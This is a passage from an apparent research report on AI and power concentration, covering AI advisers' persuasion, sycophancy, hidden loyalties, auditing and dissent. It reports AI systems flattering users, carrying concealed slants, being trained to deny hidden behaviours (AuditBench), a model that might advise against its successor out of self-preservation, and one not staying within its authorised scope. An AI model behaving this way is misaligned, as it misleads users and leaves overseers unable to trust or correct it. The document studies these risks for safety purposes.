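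Some safeguards also work against others. Sharing strong capabilities widely makes a coup harder but puts dangerous tools in more hands. Buying from several suppliers limits the reach of any one hidden loyalty, but it also lets the buyer go to another supplier when one refuses to help.

### What companies and governments have adopted

AI companies have already written some of these rules. The current version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have historically needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider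 whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and its holders act openly.

The constitution is therefore meant to restore the check that disappears when machines replace people. But Anthropic said on publication that it covers the company's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. This is a significant gap, because exceptions would matter most in cases such as models for military use.

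The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, addressed the matter less directly. OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or undermining people's autonomy and participation in civic life. It also told its models not to pursue goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, which would exclude a hidden loyalty if the training worked.

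Each company can rewrite its document at any time. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow its rules when it is pressured or cleverly deceived, and someone who can retrain the model can remove the rules. Publishing them still has some value, because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the rules, and employees can object when a company departs from them.

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company could hold a government to such limits. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged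 the label in court. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. The two restrictions covered surveillance and automated force, which are central to the worries about loyal AI in government. Anthropic could refuse to supply what it objected to, so its terms did limit how the department used Anthropic's models. But they could not stop the department from turning to a competitor, and the government could penalize Anthropic for refusing. This weakens the argument that no one can remove contract terms unilaterally, at least where several companies offer similar models.

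The department also had a reasonable case. An elected government answers to voters and courts, while a private company answers mostly to its owners. People who fear concentrated power should be uneasy about letting a few chief executives veto military operations, even if they agree with how one of them used that veto. A law that set the limits would bind the department and all its suppliers, and voters could change it.

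The most recent attempt at common rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described the voluntary accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish violations.

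Even if these audits were well run, they would miss much of the danger that Torges describes. A board committee might catch a chief executive who planted a hidden loyalty in the company's AI, if the directors were independent of him. But it has no authority over a president who wants loyal weapons, and it would have little reason to report a company partnership with the president that it had approved.

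Most of today's safeguards against a seizure of power are older than AI. Coups are illegal, courts can overrule presidents, and American service members have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. But that last duty applies to people. A drone that replaces a pilot will refuse unlawful orders only if someone decides to design it that way, and that decision may be made by a commander who would rather not have the check.

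## Whether people could trust and reach AI advisers

The designers of AI advisers make choices much like those of the drone's designer, and the people who rely on the advice seldom see those choices. If the advice is wrong, slanted or available to only a few, people in the future may be no wiser than people are now, even if nobody has seized power.

### Four tests of a trustworthy adviser

Suppose a town council asks an AI adviser whether to build a flood wall. The adviser could underestimate the river. It could favour the wall because its developer has a deal with the builder, or praise the mayor's plan because she plainly likes it. The councillors, who know little about rivers, might notice none of this until the town floods. A trustworthy adviser would pass four tests:

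- It is accurate. Its claims are true, and it is no more confident than its record justifies.
- It serves the person asking and has no hidden loyalty to a developer, an advertiser or a government.
- It does not flatter. It tells people unwelcome things when these bear on the decision.
- People who know much less than the adviser can check its accuracy, loyalty and candour.

An adviser can pass some of these tests and fail others. A bank's chatbot might make only true statements about the bank's pension but never mention a cheaper one. A sycophantic adviser, which tells users what they want to hear, may not be secretly working for anyone else.

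Checking whether an AI adviser's advice is good is the hardest part to arrange. Councillors can compare its past flood forecasts with what the river did, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line. But if people ask what to fill a galaxy with, no later event will show that the advice was bad. If people come to defer to AI on factual questions, as Torges expects, they might also trust it on moral questions, where a record of accurate flood forecasts is weak evidence of good advice.

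### Persuasive before wise

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, worries that AI may learn to change people's minds well before it learns which conclusions are worth reaching. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* in 2026, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the best systems' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

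One plausible cause of such a lag is that current AI learns much less from each example than a person does and makes up for it with an enormous number of examples. This works for games, mathematics and code, where a computer can mark millions of attempts, but a commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it works badly for philosophy and long-range strategy. Persuasion is much easier to mark than philosophy, since a developer only has to ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation.

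*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems, human persuaders or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

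| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | Extra shift that AI caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but did not produce a statistically significant improvement in their results.

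In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

AI persuaded people better than coached debaters did, mainly by writing more. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader misinformed them. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

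Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single chat therefore has little lasting effect, but someone who consults the same adviser every day would be exposed to its influence again each time. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, so their responses may not be typical.

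Experiments from 2025 support this. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a comparison of 19 models over more than 91,000 conversations, in which each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that, in separate experiments, short chats moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The American shift was nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*. Nature Asia (2025) noted that those voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might work differently.

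None of this shows that AI is bad at philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly. Superintelligent systems could devise ways to make AI philosophically competent. And developers can plausibly imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy.

These are good reasons to expect competent AI philosophers eventually, but they are weaker on timing. The argument about superintelligent systems assumes that such systems already exist, and by then they may have persuaded people of a great deal. Imitating human philosophers would produce advisers who disagree as much as the philosophers do. Dai concludes that a pause in AI development would give people time to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and to make AI better at it.

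### Whether honest advisers would warn against reckless steps

Some people hope that good AI advisers will arrive early enough to recommend such a pause themselves. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes how governments and companies could simulate the results of their policies with AI systems that are below superhuman level and at least somewhat aligned. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were a likely result, a competent and honest adviser would warn against it, and leaders who had good reason to trust the adviser could act on the warning together. In Dai's version, the systems realise that they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build their successors safely, and help people to stop.

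The same article lists ways this could fail. Developers have an incentive to train away concerns their models express about AI development. A flattering adviser will not warn a leader who wants to press ahead. And if some groups listen to cautious models while others follow reckless ones, the cautious groups will slow down and the others will overtake them.

The warning would also be hard to interpret. The article quotes David Mannheim's observation that a model that helps to build a better one guarantees its own replacement. A model that cared about its own survival would therefore have a motive to advise against continuing, whatever the real danger. A leader could not easily tell whether the advice came from good judgement or self-preservation, and a rival company's lobbyists would certainly suggest self-preservation. So the hope depends on outsiders being able to check an adviser's motives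 before the decision, without relying on the adviser's own account.

### Whose side the adviser is on

The most ordinary reason for an adviser to serve someone other than its user is advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored options 22.4%, 26.8% or 61.2% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 20% for random choice. The lowest rate is indistinguishable from chance and the highest is about three times chance, so a seller's influence on buyers depends heavily on the set-up.

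Influence alone does not show that an adviser is disloyal, since people consult advisers partly to change their minds. It is harder to say which influence is acceptable without first agreeing on the right answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and the organisers measure how opinions change. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans either to discuss 65 policy proposals from earlier polls with one of six leading models or to chat about travel. Unlike the travel chats, the policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

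But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the AI conversations did not. One possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet their opponents, which people talking to a chatbot don't. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to match the polls, since a model might produce the same shift in opinion in a very different way.

None of those six models had instructions to take a side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave a model such instructions without telling participants. The 299 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They asked it about obscure political topics and then, playing a mayor, divided a budget among four services. Democrats who had the conservative version cut education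 by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who had the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education.

Participants who recognised the bias shifted their views about as much as those who did not, and those who knew more about AI shifted slightly less. The topics were unfamiliar and the model is now old, so the size of the effect may be different today, but the experiment shows that people can notice a slant and still be swayed by it.

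A developer can slant the advice that millions of people receive. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user writes. It promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompts.

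In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts on X. Users noticed both failures because the results were grotesque. If someone had changed a few lines to tilt Grok's answers about tax slightly, users might have mistaken the tilt for ordinary disagreement.

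### The market for flattery

Recent experiments suggest that many users would stay with advisers that mislead them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to flatter mildly or strongly, and the default had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

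Next, 200 people each discussed contested policies with one of the versions, and another 198 each asked one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default, although it was instructed to remain respectful. Naveed and Fain found no differences between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, but with about 50 people per version in each study, they could detect only fairly large differences.

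Two results are more encouraging. The versions told to flatter did not get better ratings than the default, so a developer may gain little from making a model more sycophantic than it already is. People who argued with the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which is often healthy when the question is contested.

Larger experiments had already found that people prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the questions came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged the writer to be at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

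Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a more candid model. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, it made no difference whether people believed the reply came from a human or a machine. People who thought the adviser was objective were affected more strongly.

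Flattery also affects answers to factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which models gave way to the user in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, and abandoned a correct answer in 14.7%.

A company can easily make its AI more sycophantic without meaning to, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. It explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users had liked the new version in trials before the release. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for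 sycophancy and released it.

The incident shows how a company can fail without bad intent. The company measured what users approved of, and the one group that suspected a problem could offer only an impression. The incident also shows that a company can correct such an error quickly when the flattery is crude and the public can see it. If a president's private AI adviser agreed with him a little too often, there would be no public outcry to prompt a correction.

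### Looking for hidden aims

If users like flattery and often can't resist a slant they have noticed, someone else has to examine the advisers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor can do this. They trained 56 versions of an existing model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another AI system then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

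Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the auditor succeeded with more than 80% of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents describing the behaviour. It did much worse with models trained on examples, and the tool hardly helped with those that had also had the more thorough training against confession.

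These figures could be too low for a real audit, because the auditor was a fairly small model and a better one with more time would find more. They could also be too high, because the auditor knew there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and will also raise false alarms.

Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because some behaviours are harder to expose than others and repeated attempts tend to miss the same ones. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, three attempts would find the problem 93% of the time. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from another testing program, it caught the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but caught a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Using several different methods is therefore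 more useful than running the same one several times.

Auditors can also read the intermediate steps that many current systems write out before they answer, which may reveal an aim that the answer conceals. This works only if the steps are legible and reflect how the model actually reached its answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its most capable released model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. If later models continue in that direction, auditors will lose one of their best sources of evidence as the advice becomes more important.

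### Who gets the best advice

An excellent adviser does little for public deliberation if most people can't use it. During 2026 developers increasingly gave their strongest models to selected users first. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month and also restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

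Models that never leave the company matter more than a delay of a few days, which is trivial. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). A company's staff may therefore have a better mathematical adviser than anyone outside. Such exclusive access is also a route to power, and it can leave one side of a public debate far better advised than the other.

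Price also limits which AI advisers people can use. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a subscription at $200 a month, ten times the price of its standard one. A year's subscription costs $2,400, more than the average person earns in a year in the world's poorest countries. Even with the same model, people who can pay for more computing power may get better answers, because many systems improve when they work on a question for longer. A tenant with a free adviser might have to negotiate with a landlord whose adviser has spent an hour on the lease.

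Open-weight models are a partial answer. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and no company can withdraw it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by around three months on average, and it was still reporting a lag in May 2026. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

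Open weights do not guarantee that a model is honest either. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their hidden behaviours in open-weight models, and tools that read a model's internal workings were less useful on average for finding them than the best methods of questioning the model from outside.

### The case for restriction

Companies have good reasons to hold some models back. A system that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk in cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face showed that such skills can do harm even when no user intends it. A company can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, and people who have them can train the safeguards away. Delaying a release by a few weeks can also give defenders time to repair their software. If a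 system could help someone start a deadly pandemic, the harm from one misuse might exceed any benefit of wider access to public debate.

These reasons apply much more to particular skills than to advice in general. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests but still answers other questions, so the restriction doesn't affect someone who wants advice on how to vote on a pension reform.

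Persuasion is hard to separate from good advice. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, AI persuades by supplying many relevant claims quickly, and a good teacher does much the same. Making the AI slower and briefer removed its advantage over human experts, but people also felt they had learned less. Restricting access would not solve this problem, because the few who kept it would have the persuasive system to themselves.

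Restriction also leaves fewer people to notice faults. OpenAI's own testing let the sycophantic GPT-4o through, and ordinary users exposed it within days.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to warn people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model instructed to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

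In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) labelled manipulative messages as they appeared. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, and those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that aim. But Smith and colleagues had built the manipulator themselves, so they had a good idea of what to label. Manipulative messages from a real adviser with an unknown aim would be harder to identify.

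Warnings can also weaken good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a model's ability to correct misconceptions. People who heard nothing about bias moved 1.20 points away from the misconception on a scale from 0 to 4, while people who received the stronger of two messages about the model's political bias moved 0.86. A politician who disliked an honest adviser could therefore make it less persuasive by calling it partisan. Warnings help deliberation only if someone has checked which advisers deserve them and people can tell which those are.

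Outside audits are the most direct way to check whether AI advisers are trustworthy. Auditors need access to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell, freedom to publish their findings, and some independence from the developers who pay them. On present evidence, they would catch crude faults fairly often and well-hidden ones much less often, so a clean report should raise people's trust only somewhat. Auditors will also increasingly use AI tools, so trusting an audit will partly mean trusting whoever built those tools.

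People can check one adviser's answers against a rival's without anyone's permission. If three advisers each get one question in ten wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 3% of the time. But developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the advisers will share many errors. Hewitt and colleagues found that models from six companies affected people's views in strikingly similar ways. Competition also pushes all the companies towards flattery, because customers like it. Rivalry would work better if, as in a courtroom, one adviser had to find the faults in another's argument. Even then, the advisers would need similar resources, or the one that produced more claims might win.

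Some developers have also published rules on honesty. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not tell even white lies, and treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of their own. A model may not follow its published rules, as the default model's poor results in Naveed and Fain's tests suggest, but publishing the rules makes it harder to change them quietly. When Grok went wrong in July 2025, reporters could find the instruction about politically incorrect claims because xAI had started publishing its prompts two months earlier. Publishing everything that shapes an adviser's answers, including instructions from advertisers and governments, would be more useful than publishing general principles.

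Guaranteed public access addresses a different problem from the other measures, and it could do harm without them. If everyone received the same slanted adviser for free, its slant would spread much further than if only a few people could afford it. Guaranteed access therefore makes sense mainly for advisers that independent auditors have examined.

One option is a publicly owned AI adviser. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. It was well behind the best commercial models, and a much weaker public adviser will not help people argue with those who have better ones. Governments could instead require companies to offer their best general advice to everyone within a fixed time of using it themselves. They could also pay for people who cannot afford it, as many states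 do for lawyers. Companies could still withhold dangerous skills, but an independent body would judge which skills qualify, so that a company could not label advice dangerous just to keep it to itself.

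## Whether dissent and collective choice would survive

If independent auditors approved an AI adviser and everyone could use it, most people would have less reason to think questions through for themselves, and anyone who rejected its advice would look stubborn. Disagreement could then fade without anyone suppressing it. Many people would see no loss in that if the advice were good, which raises the question of what disagreement contributes.

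### What a silenced opinion is worth

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for protecting dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it survive a challenge. Mill thought that in most disputes each side has part of the truth, so even a majority that is mostly right needs its opponents to supply the rest.

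Mill added that anyone who silences an opinion for being false assumes that he cannot be mistaken. Governments act on fallible judgements all the time, for example when they ban quack medicines, but Mill held that we are entitled to act on an opinion only because other people have been free to refute it and have failed. That freedom matters a great deal for questions such as what to fill a galaxy with, where later events cannot expose bad advice and open attempts to refute it are almost the only test.

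People would still need dissenters even if an AI adviser could make the best case for any view. Mill argued similarly that it was not enough to hear the other side's arguments from one's own teachers, and that one had to hear them from people who believed them. A superhuman adviser could probably defend a view better than its believers can, but it would do so only when asked, and people seldom ask for the case against something they feel sure of. Dissenters speak up without being asked. They may also know things the adviser doesn't, such as what it is like to live under the policy being debated.

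Mill's argument for free speech rests mainly on what listeners gain, so it does not clearly protect a program that posts the same argument under ten thousand names. Listeners learn nothing new from the repetition, and they may conclude that many people agree.

### One hundred and one voters

A simple calculation shows another harm from losing dissent. If 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person judges independently and is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. With 1,001 such people, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

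If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all repeat one adviser who is also right 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 55%, although nobody has become a worse judge. Most of this drop happens well before everyone conforms. If 11 people repeat the adviser and the other 90 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If 21 people repeat the adviser, the figure is about 58%.

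People should still listen to a good adviser. If it is right 90% of the time, copying it is better than holding the independent vote. Counting its answer as 11 extra votes in that vote is better still, and makes the group right about 93% of the time. Eleven is the best weight because 11 independent people who all agreed would have about nine-to-one odds of being right, the same as the adviser. The group gets the extra three points only if people make up their minds before they hear the advice.

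Human votes add less as the AI adviser improves. If it were right 99.9% of the time, the votes of 101 such people would add almost nothing. But that accuracy may not carry over to moral or political questions, or to the few topics where the developer has slanted the advice. Independent judgement is most useful on those questions because it gives people some chance of noticing that the advice is wrong or slanted.

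The theorem also assumes that each person is right more than half the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it even less likely to be right. A society with a widespread prejudice may be in that position. The theorem does not apply to questions without a correct answer, where a vote is simply a way to settle a dispute.

### Groups that agree too soon

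The 101 people vote once, but real communities keep investigating, and their early conclusions affect what they investigate next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

The models are easiest to picture as a group of doctors choosing between two treatments. Everyone knows how often the old treatment works. The new one is slightly better, but nobody knows that yet. In each round, every doctor gives her patients whichever treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. A doctor who prefers the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. If all the doctors come to prefer the old treatment, nobody tests the new one and the group never discovers its mistake.

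Early bad luck can lead a group to abandon the better option. Suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 55%. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients will produce fewer than five successes about 26% of the time. If every doctor sees every result, a run of unlucky trials can lead them all to abandon the new treatment. If each doctor hears only from her two neighbours in a ring, some will probably keep using it until its advantage shows. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but settled on the better option more often.

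He used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach tissue found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed it was right.

Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as isolation. Doctors who start with strong opinions keep testing the new treatment despite early disappointments, so they can safely share all their results. The best groups disagree for a while and then reach agreement, but a group whose members are both stubborn and poorly connected may fail to agree for a very long time.

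*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, later narrowed the finding by varying the size of the group, the amount of data and the difference between the options. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small samples and options that were nearly equal. In the example of the two treatments, if each trial had 1,000 patients, the new treatment would succeed in fewer than half of the patients in less than one trial in a thousand, so there would rarely be a misleading result to share.

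These models therefore give no general reason to keep people from hearing each other, but they do support protecting dissent when evidence is scarce and people stop exploring options they have rejected. Decisions about how to live with digital minds may well meet these conditions, because there are few societies to learn from and each trial could take decades.

If everyone consulted the same adviser, they would be at least as closely connected as the doctors in Zollman's model who see every result. A wise adviser could counteract this by recommending that a few towns keep trying an unpopular option so that everyone could learn from it. Zollman's doctors never do that, because each uses what looks best at the time. But someone would have to want the adviser to do this, and the towns would have to be free to choose differently from the rest.

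### How AI could weaken dissent

The best evidence that AI can suppress dissent concerns surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared Chinese government purchases of facial recognition systems with records of local unrest. Unrest led local authorities to buy more of the technology, and places that had bought more had less unrest afterwards. The study suggests that facial recognition helps suppress unrest, though evidence from one authoritarian country can't show how a democracy would use it.

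People may also censor themselves when nobody has threatened them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became news, even though reading those articles was legal. At that time, governments still relied on human analysts, which limited how much they could examine closely. A language model that can read every message in a country removes much of that limit.

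Automated enforcement could stop people from acting on their disagreement. In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who appeared in public without a headscarf and send them warnings. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission said the authorities had added drones and a phone app for reporting women in vehicles. Iran still relies on people to carry out many of the punishments, and people sometimes refuse. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without authorisation, which an automated gate would not have done unless its designers had allowed for such a case.

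Perfect enforcement would also remove evidence that people need in order to change their minds. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and many couples broke the law. Their lives probably helped to persuade friends and relatives that the law was wrong. If the police had caught every couple immediately, people would have had far less chance to see how such couples lived.

The evidence that AI makes people think alike is weaker. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the resulting stories as better on average, but the stories resembled each other more than those of writers who worked alone. This may not apply to politics, but Hewitt and colleagues' finding that models from six companies moved people's policy views in similar ways is some evidence of a similar effect there. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically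 in 2021 that a group can make worse decisions when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each member's own judgement, as in the example of the 101 voters.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes how such changes could spread through competition. People are likely to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win through efficiency, but their work expresses values their human members would not have chosen, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study also notes that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself.

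AI can also help dissenters by translating a pamphlet, explaining a citizen's legal rights, or finding the weak point in a government's figures. Whether it helps them more than it helps the authorities depends largely on who controls the systems and who can see what people ask them.

### Protection for people who speak up inside companies

Some dissenters matter more because of what they know. If a company has planted a hidden loyalty in its models, an engineer may be the only person who can tell the public. Lawmakers have started to protect such people.

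California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes furthest in the United States in protecting AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models to punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person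 who used it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out a salesperson or contractor who happens to learn the same facts. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It might not help an engineer who discovers that her company's model slants its advice on a merger, because nobody would die and the damage would be hard to price. She would have a better case if the slant also broke a commitment in the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish. Otherwise she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report breaches of the law.

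The European Union protects whistleblowers more broadly. From August 2026 its whistleblower directive explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The directive protects contractors and current and former employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, and an AI adviser that flatters officials or gently steers them towards its developer's interests may not breach any law.

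New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had no whistleblower section like California's when the governor signed it in December 2025, so employees in New York had to rely on the state's general protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover contractors as well as employees.

All of these laws depend on employees being present to notice something, and automated research would leave fewer of them.

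### Institutions that no longer need people

Dissent changes what a society does only if those in charge have some reason to respond. Ball argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and AI could help a usurper by reducing that dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the dependence could disappear, and human influence with it, even if nobody tries to seize power.

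Kulveit and colleagues claim that the economy, culture and the state currently give people a fair amount of what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. The researchers think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas do the work, mostly to earn money they can spend on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did the work instead, wages would no longer give most people a say in what the economy produces.

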